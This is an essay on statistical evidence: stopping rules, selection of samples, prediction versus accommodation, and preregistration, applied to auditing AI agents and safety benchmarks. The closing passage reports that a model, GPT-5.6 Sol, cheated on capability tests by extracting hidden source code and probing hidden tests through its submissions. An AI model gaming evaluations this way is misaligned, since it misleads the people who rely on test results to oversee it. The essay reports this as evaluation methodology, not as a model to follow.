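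The statistician David Cox objected at the 1959 meeting that this answers a different question. He said the prior makes tiny effects improbable from the start, whereas a significance test only checks whether the data are consistent with zero effect. Savage agreed that such a prior would often misrepresent what people believe, but he thought they should then choose a better prior rather than a method that conflicts with every possible prior.

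Barnard, who had taught Savage the principle, now took a position in between. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when people choose among hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability. But someone checking whether the data agree with a single hypothesis has no likelihood ratio to calculate, and Barnard thought the stopping rule matters there. If a believer in extrasensory perception keeps running trials until the result is significant at the one-in-10,000 level, Barnard would look at how long it took. Savage objected that even in this case the alternatives are fairly clear, since the believer presumably expects scores above chance.

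People who inspect a working system without a plan are often in the position that worried Barnard. They have one claim, that the system is safe enough, and think of a specific way it could be false only after they see something odd in the logs. The 1/k bound does not protect them until they have specified a rival claim.

### How the evidence reached the investigator

Bayesians still can't ignore where their data came from. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Should she switch to door 2?

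Suppose a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, revealing a goat. If the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind one of the other two doors, she should switch to door 2. He was certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would have chosen it only half the time if the car is behind door 1, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of door 2. If he instead opened one of the other doors at random and happened to find a goat, he was equally likely to open door 3 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and switching doesn't help, even though the contestant sees the same goat.

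Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk discuss a similar puzzle in *Some Teasers Concerning Conditional Probabilities* (1982). A man has two children, and we learn that one is a boy. If we learned this by asking whether he has at least one boy, the chance that both are boys is one in three. If we met him walking with a son, and he was equally likely to bring either child, the chance is one in two. The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in *Conditional Probability* (1985) that we can't say how new information should change a probability unless we have a protocol, meaning the rule that determined what we would learn in each possible case.

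The protocol used to gather safety evidence can matter more than the evidence itself. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's refund agent fails seriously in 20% or 2% of its tasks. The company has 50 transcripts and gives her five, none of which shows a serious failure.

If somebody drew the five transcripts at random, the chance that all would be clean is about 0.33 (0.8⁵) at a 20% failure rate and about 0.90 (0.98⁵) at a 2% rate. The likelihood ratio for 20% against 2% is therefore about 0.36, which favours the lower rate by nearly three to one.

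If someone picked five of the 50 transcripts because they were clean, the ratio is about 1. Even an agent that fails 20% of the time would produce about 40 clean transcripts out of 50. The company could almost certainly have found five whichever rate is true, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the rate from seeing them.

If instead somebody who reliably recognises failures picked the five worst of the 50 transcripts, and these are clean, then all 50 must be clean. The evidence then favours the lower rate by about 25,000 to one.

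If the auditor doesn't know how the company chose the transcripts, she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks the company was equally likely to have drawn them at random or picked them for being clean, whatever the failure rate. The probability of receiving five clean transcripts is then about 0.66 at the higher rate and 0.95 at the lower one, which favours the lower rate by only 1.4 to one. She could get a better answer by asking the company how it chose them.

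None of this contradicts the likelihood principle. The auditor's full observation includes both that the five transcripts are clean and that the company gave her these five, and the probability of that observation depends on how the company chose them.

### When the collection process can be ignored

It is consistent for Bayesians to ignore why an experimenter stopped and yet insist on knowing why a company chose five transcripts. Fletcher gives the mathematics that explains the difference. The probability of a result is the probability of the observations multiplied by the probability that the experiment would stop where it did, given those observations. If someone tosses a coin until the heads are far enough ahead, the decision to stop depends only on tosses already on record. Given those tosses, the probability of stopping is the same whether or not the coin is fair, so it cancels out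 of the likelihood ratio. Someone who picks clean transcripts is using information the auditor doesn't have, the contents of the transcripts left out, so the probability of that selection doesn't cancel.

The statistician Donald Rubin gave general conditions in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). A Bayesian or likelihoodist can ignore the process that left some data unseen if both of these are true:

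- Given what the investigators did see, the chance that these particular data would be missing doesn't depend on what the missing data contain.
- The workings of that process and the quantity under study are unrelated, so that learning about one would reveal nothing about the other.

Suppose an engineer at the refund company stopped reading transcripts because what she had read so far looked good. She satisfies the first condition if every transcript she read is in the file, but violates it if she left out the ones that looked bad. A colleague who skipped long transcripts is a borderline case. If the company knows the length of every transcript and the analysis accounts for length, nobody needs to know anything else about how he chose. But his reading is then evidence about short transcripts only, so it doesn't cover the disputes, which are in the long ones.

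The second condition fails if the company reads more transcripts from the agents it worries about, because the size of the sample is then a clue to the failure rate. Berger and Wolpert (1988) allow for a similar case in *The likelihood principle*, where they say that a Bayesian might change her prior if she suspects that an experimenter's existing beliefs influenced the choice of stopping rule. Statisticians call such a rule informative, and Fletcher notes that all sides agree that informative rules matter.

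Error statisticians can calculate an error probability as if there had been no selection only if Rubin's two conditions hold and the pattern of missing data does not depend on the data the investigators saw. Stopping when the result looks good violates this third condition, though it satisfies Rubin's two.

### What remains in dispute

Both camps would reject five transcripts that somebody picked for being clean. Fletcher points out that both also want to plan experiments that are unlikely to mislead. They continue to disagree about whether an experiment's chance of misleading matters once the results are in and the collection process meets Rubin's conditions. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025), Mayo holds that likelihood ratios measure only how well hypotheses fit the data compared with each other, not how reliable that comparison is. *Five Bayesian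 Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends the opposite view, that the decision to stop collecting data has no bearing on how strong the evidence is.

Some Bayesians take a middle position. Gelman (2014) writes in *Stopping rules Bayesian analysis* that the stopping rule enters a Bayesian analysis in two places, inference and model checking. He builds models with Bayesian methods and then tries to refute them. The psychologist Brian Haig says in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) that Gelman regards this philosophy as essentially error-statistical.

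The disagreement matters less in practice if the hypotheses were fixed. Suppose an engineer draws transcripts at random to compare failure rates of 20% and 2%, and the first 12 are all clean. The likelihood ratio is about 11 in favour of 2%. If she had planned to read exactly 12, an agent with a 20% failure rate would have had about a 7% chance of producing 12 clean transcripts. If she had planned to continue until the ratio reached 10, however long it took, the same agent would have had between an 8% and a 10% chance of reaching it. A Bayesian ignores this difference and an error statistician doesn't, but it would change few decisions about the agent. If the engineer instead tests a single hypothesis after every transcript and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the Armitage figures show how far the real risk of a false alarm can rise above 5%.

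## Does a result predicted in advance count for more than one explained afterwards?

Long before statisticians argued about stopping rules, philosophers of science argued about whether a result supports a theory more strongly if the theorist predicted it than if she already knew it and built the theory to fit. They call the second case accommodation.

Suppose two engineers at the refund company make the same claim, that the agent fails seriously only on refunds in Japanese yen and South Korean won. Ruth writes it down in January. In February the agent handles 1,000 refunds, 100 in each of ten currencies, and three go seriously wrong, two in yen and one in won. In March Sam, who has never seen Ruth's note, notices the currencies of the three failures and makes the same claim. Do the February failures support Ruth's claim more strongly than Sam's?

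### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

William Whewell, a Victorian philosopher and historian of science, would have said yes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were well suited "to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers would care about them.

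Whewell overstated his case, since predictions do sometimes succeed by chance. If currency makes no difference to the agent, each failure has a one in five chance of being in yen or won, and all three will be about 0.8% of the time. But Sam's claim could have arisen by chance much more easily, because he would have named whichever two currencies came up. Three failures fall within no more than two of the ten currencies about 28% of the time. He might also have noticed a pattern in some other feature. If he was ready to sort the refunds by nine other features as well as currency, each with ten equal groups and all independent of each other, his chance of finding at least one such pattern was about 96%.

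John Maynard Keynes thought the timing was irrelevant. In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) he wrote that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary", using Peirce's word for naming a property before drawing the sample. He suggested that prediction seems valuable because people usually have a reason for a hypothesis they propose before seeing the data, but may have none for one they read off the data.

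Ruth could have a very good reason. Payment systems often record amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so ten dollars becomes 1,000 cents. Yen and won have no smaller unit in everyday use. If the company's other eight currencies all divide into hundredths, an agent that always multiplies by 100 will refund the correct amount in those eight but 100 times too much in yen and won.

Bayesian arithmetic shows how much the reason matters. The three failures were 125 times as likely to all be in yen or won if the agent fails only in those currencies as if currency makes no difference. This likelihood ratio is the same for both engineers. Suppose Ruth's reason gave her claim a one in ten chance before February, and the only alternative was that currency makes no difference. Her claim is now about 93% probable. Sam might also have thought there was a one in ten chance that the agent fails in only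 two currencies, but without a reason to single any out, he would have had to spread that chance over 45 pairs. His claim is now about 24% probable.

If Ruth had drawn her two currencies out of a hat, she would also end up at 24%, as Keynes would expect. A blind guess is unlikely to pass the test by luck, but it is also unlikely to be right. Even if the agent does fail in only two currencies, she would have a 1 in 45 chance of naming them. Error statisticians and Bayesians disagree here, as they do about stopping rules. An error statistician would point out that Ruth's guess passed a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, against 28% for Sam's search. A Bayesian would answer that this doesn't make the guess any more likely to be right.

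### Timing itself, or something that timing indicates

Keynes's argument is an objection to what philosophers now call strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. It is compatible with weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a good reason or a reliable method. Weak predictivists can accept that Ruth's January note is evidence that she had a reason, but that the note has no further value once everyone knows the reason.

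Mayo's class average already counts against the more extreme view that accommodated results don't support a theory at all. Dellsén (2025) gives another objection in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. Suppose Ruth had at first named only the yen, and had added the won after seeing a failure there. On the extreme view, none of the three failures could support her revised claim, because she would have built it to fit them, even though two of them had supported the worse claim it replaced. Dellsén also rejects ordinary strong predictivism, because on every current theory of justification, how somebody came up with a belief has no bearing on whether it is justified.

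Mercury's orbit is a problem for the view that a result counts for more if it was predicted in advance. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference. Scientists still regard it as strong evidence for his theory, and Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, uses it to dismiss the idea that data must be new to count. The historian Stephen Brush studied other episodes, including the revival of the big bang theory, and found that whether the theory or the evidence came first hadn't affected how scientists judged the theory. He made an exception for Mendeleev's predictions from the periodic table, but other scholars dispute it.

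Elie Zahar and John Worrall suggested asking whether the theorist used the data to build the theory. Data she didn't use are "use-novel", however old they are. Einstein is often taken to have built general relativity without using Mercury's orbit, so on this definition he predicted something astronomers already knew. By the same standard, Ruth could have made her claim in March and still have predicted the failures, as long as she worked only from the agent's code.

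Critics objected that this makes the strength of evidence depend on the theorist's private thoughts, such as whether Einstein had Mercury in mind when he developed general relativity. Worrall later answered that data count for less only if they were needed to construct the theory. He illustrates this with the wave theory of light, which says that light is a wave but doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can find the wavelength of sodium light by passing it through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. Those bands support the theory with this wavelength added only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself.

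Sam's claim has a blank of this kind. He started with the idea that failures might depend on currency, then used the three failures to fill in which currencies. On Worrall's account, the failures support "yen and won" only if something else shows that currency matters. Ruth had no blank to fill, because she derived both currencies from how the agent handles decimal places. But if a colleague shows Sam the code in April, he can derive the same two currencies without using the failures, and the failures will then support his claim as strongly as they support hers.

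### What success shows about the person predicting

Patrick Maher's 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* gives the best-known example in favour of giving predictions more weight. A man watches 99 coin tosses, which follow no obvious pattern, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. In another version, a woman writes down 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. Her first 99 turn out to be right, and her hundredth is also heads. Both people propose the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it, but most of us would bet on heads only if the woman had predicted it.

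Maher thinks this is because her success is evidence of a reliable method. The man has shown only that he can remember what he saw. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so luck is the better explanation only if the ability to foresee coin tosses is even rarer than that.

Ruth's success is much less impressive, at one in 125, but it also gives the company some reason to trust her method in new cases. If the company starts paying refunds in Kuwaiti dinars, which divide into thousandths, and Ruth predicts that they will be ten times too small, her success in February makes this warning more credible. Sam's claim is no use for predicting what will happen with dinars unless he finds out why the refunds in yen and won went wrong.

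Marc Lange changed the coin example to show that timing isn't what matters there either. He made the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both people say that the next toss will be tails, and we now trust the man who watched nearly as much as the woman who predicted. Lange explains that we can see for ourselves that something ties this sequence together, whereas when the sequence looked random, only her success suggested that there was anything to find. "Yen and won" likewise looks like an arbitrary pair until someone points out that they are the company's only two currencies without a smaller unit. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher has not shown that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way, and treats Maher's view as a less well formulated version of his own.

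Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If an archer hits a small target, that is evidence she aims well, but not if somebody painted the target around her arrow after it landed. A theorist whose theory fits the data may have designed it to fit, or she may have a way of choosing theories that tends to lead to the truth. If we know she didn't design it to fit, the fit is evidence that she chooses theories well, but if we know she did, we don't need that explanation for the fit.

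White thinks this advantage would remain even for someone who had all of the theorist's evidence. Suppose Sam's manager has read the same code as Ruth and follows her reasoning about decimal places. He may still be unsure how often engineers who read code this way are right about what an AI agent will do. Ruth's success gives him some evidence about that, which he couldn't get from the code. White therefore calls his view strong, but Dellsén classes it as weak because the prediction is still a sign of something else.

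Dellsén's label fits this case better. The manager learns something about how Ruth reads code, and he would have learned just as much if she had made her claim in March without looking at the failures.

### The risk of fitting noise

Accommodation can also go wrong because real data contain chance variation. If a theorist adjusts a theory until it fits every detail, the theory will fit the chance variation too and do badly on new cases, which statisticians call overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

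In their example, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. But if both propose the same theory, or we can measure how well each theory balances fit against simplicity, it no longer matters that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't.

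Hitchcock and Sober use a measure from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A higher score means the model should predict new data better. Suppose Sam compares a model in which all ten currencies share one failure rate with a model in which each has its own. Giving each currency its own rate raises the logarithm by about 5 but adds nine parameters, so the score falls by about 4 and the extra detail probably fits noise.

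A model with one rate for yen and won and another for the remaining eight currencies does better, raising the log-likelihood by almost 5 with only one more parameter. These scores are rough because there are only three failures. The parameter count also leaves out Sam's choice of the pair, which he fitted to the data too. To check the effect of that choice, he can shuffle the currencies among the 1,000 refunds many times and count how often the three failures fall within any two currencies. He will get about 28%, the same figure that made his claim look weak earlier. Ruth doesn't need this correction, because she named one pair without using the failures.

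Predicted results can be biased too. Mayo points out that researchers can bias their interpretation of data toward a hypothesis they already hold as easily as they can invent a hypothesis to fit data they already have. Dellsén argues that data explained afterwards are more trustworthy in one respect, because nobody can fake data to fit a hypothesis that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can also produce false data to fit a hypothesis without meaning to. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, though the radiation doesn't exist.

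If Ruth scores the February refunds herself, she may treat a borderline mistake in yen as serious and the same mistake in euros as minor. Sam had no theory about currencies when the failures came in, so he had no reason to score the two differently. But Dellsén's argument applies less strongly to a company than to a scientist with no stake in the result. A company usually wants to find that failures are confined to a small part of its business, and that hope can affect how it scores the data before anyone has thought of currencies.

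### Popper's severity and preregistration

Karl Popper also wanted scientists to make risky predictions, but he measured severity differently from Mayo, who asks how likely a test would have been to expose a false claim. Popper divided the probability of the evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge, by its probability given background knowledge alone. If Ruth's claim is true, any serious failure must be in yen or won, so the first probability is 1. If background knowledge gives no reason to expect currency to matter, the probability that all three failures are in yen or won is 0.008. The severity is therefore 1 divided by 0.008, or 125, for both Ruth and Sam.

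*Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2025) builds on this difference. Rubin imagines a researcher who runs many tests, reports the one significant result, and pretends to have expected it. This lowers severity in Mayo's sense, and a detailed preregistration could help readers discover what the researcher did. But Popper's formula contains only the hypothesis, the evidence and the background knowledge, so the researcher's search doesn't change the severity it gives. Rubin concludes that preregistration may help people judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's.

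Popper required a "sincere" attempt to refute the hypothesis. Rubin argues that he meant the evidence should be improbable given background knowledge, and the test should compare the hypothesis with an accepted rival that makes a different prediction, rather than anything about the researcher's state of mind. Other scientists can judge both conditions without a preregistration. Popper expected colleagues with different biases to criticise a biased researcher's work.

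Mayo replies that someone who picks out favourable results isn't sincerely trying to find flaws, and that Popper relies on people's judgement to catch this, which is where bias enters. Rubin answers that the judgement belongs to the whole scientific community. That may be a good answer for a published theory that rivals will test for years. It is less reassuring for the refund company, where perhaps three people will read Sam's claim before somebody decides to keep the agent running in the other eight currencies. Those readers could work out the 125 themselves, but they couldn't tell from it whether he had tried one way of sorting the failures or ten.

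Rubin and Mayo also disagree about which error rate applies. Suppose a researcher preregisters three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that succeeds. Mayo would count all three, as in the hormone study, and put the chance of at least one false alarm at 14%. Rubin says that 14% applies to a joint claim about all three hypotheses, and that the rate for a claim about one of them is still 5%. He is right that running the other two tests doesn't make the reported one more prone to false alarms. But readers see the claim only because its test succeeded, so they are judging selected evidence, like the auditor to whom the company gave five clean transcripts.

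Rubin's other argument concerns preregistration as people practise it. Its supporters describe it as "a plan, not a prison", and he cites surveys in which most preregistered studies departed from their plans. The researchers often had good reason. A researcher may plan to compare two groups with Student's t-test, find that one group varies much more than the other, and switch to Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. If she repeated the study many times, she would sometimes use one test and sometimes the other, and other samples would lead her to make other unplanned changes. Nobody can say how many tests her procedure includes, so nobody can calculate its error rate. Mayo herself says that severity is low when we have no idea how to compute it.

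If the researcher refuses to make any changes, she will sometimes use a test whose assumptions are false. Rubin thinks that either choice reduces severity in Mayo's sense. He makes an exception for settings such as industrial quality control, where people understand the process well enough to follow a fixed plan. Drawing refunds at random and scoring them by a fixed rule may come close to that, at least until the agent does something the rule doesn't cover.

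Mayo can reply that the reason for a change matters. She and David Cox consider a researcher who switches to a regression on the logarithms of two variables. They see no need to adjust the p-value if he switched because the logarithms have a relation closer to a straight line, but they see a need if he tried both versions and chose the more significant one. Rubin objects that one version may be both straighter and more significant, and then readers have to guess why the researcher chose it.

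The psychologist Daniël Lakens replies, more practically, that reviewers can work out what other defensible analyses would have shown. Suppose Ruth planned to count any error above 50 dollars as serious, but forgot to say which exchange rate she would use for yen. A reviewer can rescore the refunds at every plausible rate. If the agent paid a hundred times too much on an ordinary refund, the error will count as serious at all of them. Rubin answers that this checks only one sample, whereas severity in Mayo's sense depends on what the procedure would do in other samples.

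Rubin's argument proves less than he claims. It implies that a researcher who followed her plan exactly is no easier to assess than one who never had a plan, simply because she would have changed it if something had gone wrong. An unknown error rate can still have a useful upper limit. If she would only ever have switched between two tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can't exceed 10%. With a plan, readers can also identify changes they might otherwise miss and ask what difference each one made.

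### What would make the date redundant

Ruth's dated note is useful because it settles several things that Sam would otherwise have to show separately. The most important is whether any evidence besides the failures links the problem to yen and won. If the agent's code multiplies every amount by 100, and a test refund in yen produces the error, it hardly matters who thought of currencies first or when.

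If nobody can explain the pattern, the company needs to know how Sam found it. With a complete list of the ways he sorted the failures, it could calculate how often such a search would find a pattern by chance. It would also need to know who decided which failures were serious, and whether that person already suspected the yen and the won. Someone who hasn't heard the claim could rescore the refunds with the currencies hidden. Ruth's note doesn't help with the scoring and may have made it worse.

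With all of this information, most weak predictivists would no longer need the date. White would still give Ruth some credit for showing that her way of reading code works. Without that information, the company can still follow Peirce and test Sam's claim on a second sample, the refunds the agent hasn't handled yet. If the next three serious failures are also in yen or won, his claim will have passed the same test as Ruth's, with the same 0.8% chance of passing by luck.

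## How far do unplanned choices move results in practice?

The 64% chance of a false alarm in the hormone study came from assuming that researchers searched 20 independent outcomes. Most researchers make more ordinary choices, such as dropping an outlier, recruiting a few more people, or deciding how to count an unreadable answer. The effects of these seemingly small choices can add up.

### Flexible choices in psychology

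Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment did nothing. They gave an imaginary researcher four freedoms:

- measuring two related outcomes and reporting whichever worked
- adding ten people to each group if the first 20 gave no significant result
- including the participants' gender in the analysis or leaving it out
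- dropping one of three experimental conditions

Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between about 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which unplanned choices made it appear that students who had just heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard a different song.

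The 61% applies to a researcher who uses every freedom and reports whatever works. How much of psychology is false also depends on how many researchers behave like this and how many of the effects they look for are real. Replications give a better idea of the actual damage. Vaccaro cites figures from one large project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large. Flexible analysis probably explains some of this gap, and journals' preference for positive results some of the rest.

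### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two (8%) did.

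Registration may have caused much of this fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much. By 2000 doctors already had good drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, so a new treatment could add less benefit. If researchers had already made the easier discoveries, later trials would have failed more often whether or not they were registered. Standards for running and reporting trials also changed over the same decades.

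Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the registered one. This is better evidence because the patients, treatments and decade are the same, and only the choice of outcome differs. Researchers who could choose their main outcome after seeing the results would have had many more successes to report, though this doesn't prove that researchers before 2000 did so.

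Comparing registered with unregistered studies from the same years rules out changes over time as an explanation for any difference, but researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways. The results are also mixed. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and found neither smaller effects nor more null results among the preregistered studies, although Vaccaro cites them when she writes that such studies tend to report both. The evidence that flexible choices can produce false positives is much clearer than the evidence that registration, as people practise it, prevents them.

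AI journals and conferences don't require preregistration, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) in *Reproducibility*, so researchers can't yet even compare results from before and after such a requirement. The evidence from AI instead comes from researchers who ran the same tests in different ways and compared the results.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

People tend to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Vaccaro tested whether language models do it too. She used nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. These choices combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment, all of which she considers defensible.

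She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore pick three models from different companies and truthfully report that all three showed human-like anchoring. Readers would take this for a robustness check, although most of the other versions would lead to a different conclusion.

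Not all of this spread comes from arbitrary choices, since some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others. Of the six things Vaccaro varied, only the rule for outliers is purely an analysis choice. Chance alone would also produce a few extreme scores among 2,430 versions. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration, not as a study of anchoring, and it is most useful as a warning about general claims. There is no single answer in her data to whether language models show anchoring, and there may be none to whether a particular model refuses harmful requests.

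Unplanned choices are a bigger problem in experiments on AI agents because these experiments cost little to run and researchers can change almost everything about them. A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people, which limits how many versions she tries. Standard machine-learning benchmarks also cost little to rerun, but their questions and metrics are fixed.

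When an experiment is cheap and quick, a researcher can easily repeat it until she gets a false alarm. If she tries 14 independent versions of an experiment in which there is nothing to find, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a better than even chance of at least one significant result. At a dollar and 30 seconds per version, she could run all 14 for $14 in seven minutes. The economist John Horton and two colleagues doubted the value of preregistering an experiment that cheap and quick, writing that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

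Low prices also let sceptics rerun the experiment themselves. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish, not the ones she abandoned. Busy reviewers rarely try other versions, and only the researcher knows how many she tried.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers write these choices down before they collect data. They record the exact version and settings of each model and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the answers. They separate hypothesis tests from exploratory analyses, and for each test they name the main outcome, the statistical method and the rule for interpreting the result. If a language model will score the answers, they record its version and instructions too. They also decide how to handle refusals and garbled answers.

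Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers who plan to try several models or prompts list all of them and commit to reporting every result. They also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro doesn't test whether the template changes what researchers report.

### The same safety questions in two formats

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safe models appear. A scaffold is software that wraps around a model, for example to give it tools or to divide a task among several copies of it. Gringras preregistered a comparison of five models, each used directly and with three scaffolds, then added a sixth model after registering. The study included 60,112 scored evaluations on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (here, agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed).

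Two of the scaffolds lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits each question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers.

Map-reduce may make models less safe, but this result could also come from a change in question format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold divided a question, it usually left the answer options out of what the copies saw. Gringras ran another experiment to measure the effect of question format alone. Five models answered 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. They answered each version once directly and once through a scaffold that showed every copy the whole question, for a total of 4,400 answers. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated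 before rounding.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format moved every score by about 5 to 20 points, except on facts about AI. It also changed which model looked best. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave a non-sycophantic answer 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 42% of the time. On the open-ended versions, Opus scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 60%.

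These differences don't show that a model behaves more safely when it answers freely, because the scoring changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by letter, while a language model graded the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but didn't preregister it, and treats the experiment as exploratory. Some samples are also very small. Only ten questions concerned facts about AI, and the plausible range for the difference on those questions is −16 to +15 points.

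A few general-knowledge questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version no longer included. For models without a scaffold, removing three such questions cut the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 points to 6.0.

The format seems to explain part of the map-reduce result. In another test, on 200 questions, Gringras gave the options back to every copy. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for the fifth.

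Averaging across models can hide large effects. Across the five models tested on sycophancy, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Someone who reported only the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference, and a company could learn almost nothing from that average about the particular model it uses.

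### Changing the scorer

Gringras registered a plan to have a language model judge the answers on the refusal benchmark. An earlier version of the paper used a simpler program that searched for words typical of refusals. Such a program can easily misclassify the long answers that scaffolds produce, in which a model may reason about a request before it complies or refuses.

The keyword scorer and the judge often disagreed. Their agreement across 11,622 answers was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings. Both found that map-reduce reduced needless refusals, by 15.3 points under the keyword scorer and 13.7 under the judge. For the other four, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated the result. One of DeepSeek's scores fell by 14.2 points under the keyword scorer and rose by 3.6 under the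 judge. An estimate of how often information leaked between steps of a task dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.

The judge can also be wrong. A second language model's judgements matched about 95% of those it checked, but a third model's refusal scores matched the judge's much less closely in a small sample. Nobody has had people rescore the answers without knowing which model or scaffold produced them, which Gringras says would be a stronger check. Still, the comparison shows that changing the scorer can affect results more than the scaffolds the study set out to test. The registered plan didn't prevent the earlier version from using the keyword scorer, but it named the judge, so readers can see that this was a departure.

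Even the treatment of unreadable answers can reverse a small result. With one scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro did 1.6 points worse on the multiple-choice questions if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but 0.6 points better if they were excluded. The drop under map-reduce was much more robust. Without Opus, it shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

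### Registering the wrong questions

Gringras's preregistration also contained a mistake that following the plan would not have fixed. It included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy that instead tested knowledge of AI, such as whether the model has a "self-attention mechanism" (a standard component of language models). Answering these questions correctly does not show whether a model flatters people.

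After noticing this, Gringras registered an addendum with real sycophancy questions and kept the old ones as a comparison unrelated to safety. The change was sensible, and readers can see it in the record. But if the study had followed its first plan, it would have reported the models' knowledge of AI as evidence about sycophancy. Registration did not reveal this problem, though reading a few of the questions probably would have.

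Other parts of the study also departed from their plans. A configuration error gave scaffolded models half the registered output length. A separately registered follow-up was supposed to use new questions but reused questions from the main study, and Gringras didn't run the planned statistical tests. Gringras rightly calls those results descriptive, but a reader who saw only the word "preregistered" could easily trust them too much.

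Some large errors come from bugs rather than choices. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point gap in scores for factual knowledge, more than twice the largest format difference in the table. The gap came from a bug in the program that read the answers, and Gringras caught it by comparing the raw answers with their scores. The refund company could check its 400 transcripts the same way, even if it never had a plan.

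### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, summarises a model's ability with its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures.

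In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, it is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
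- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

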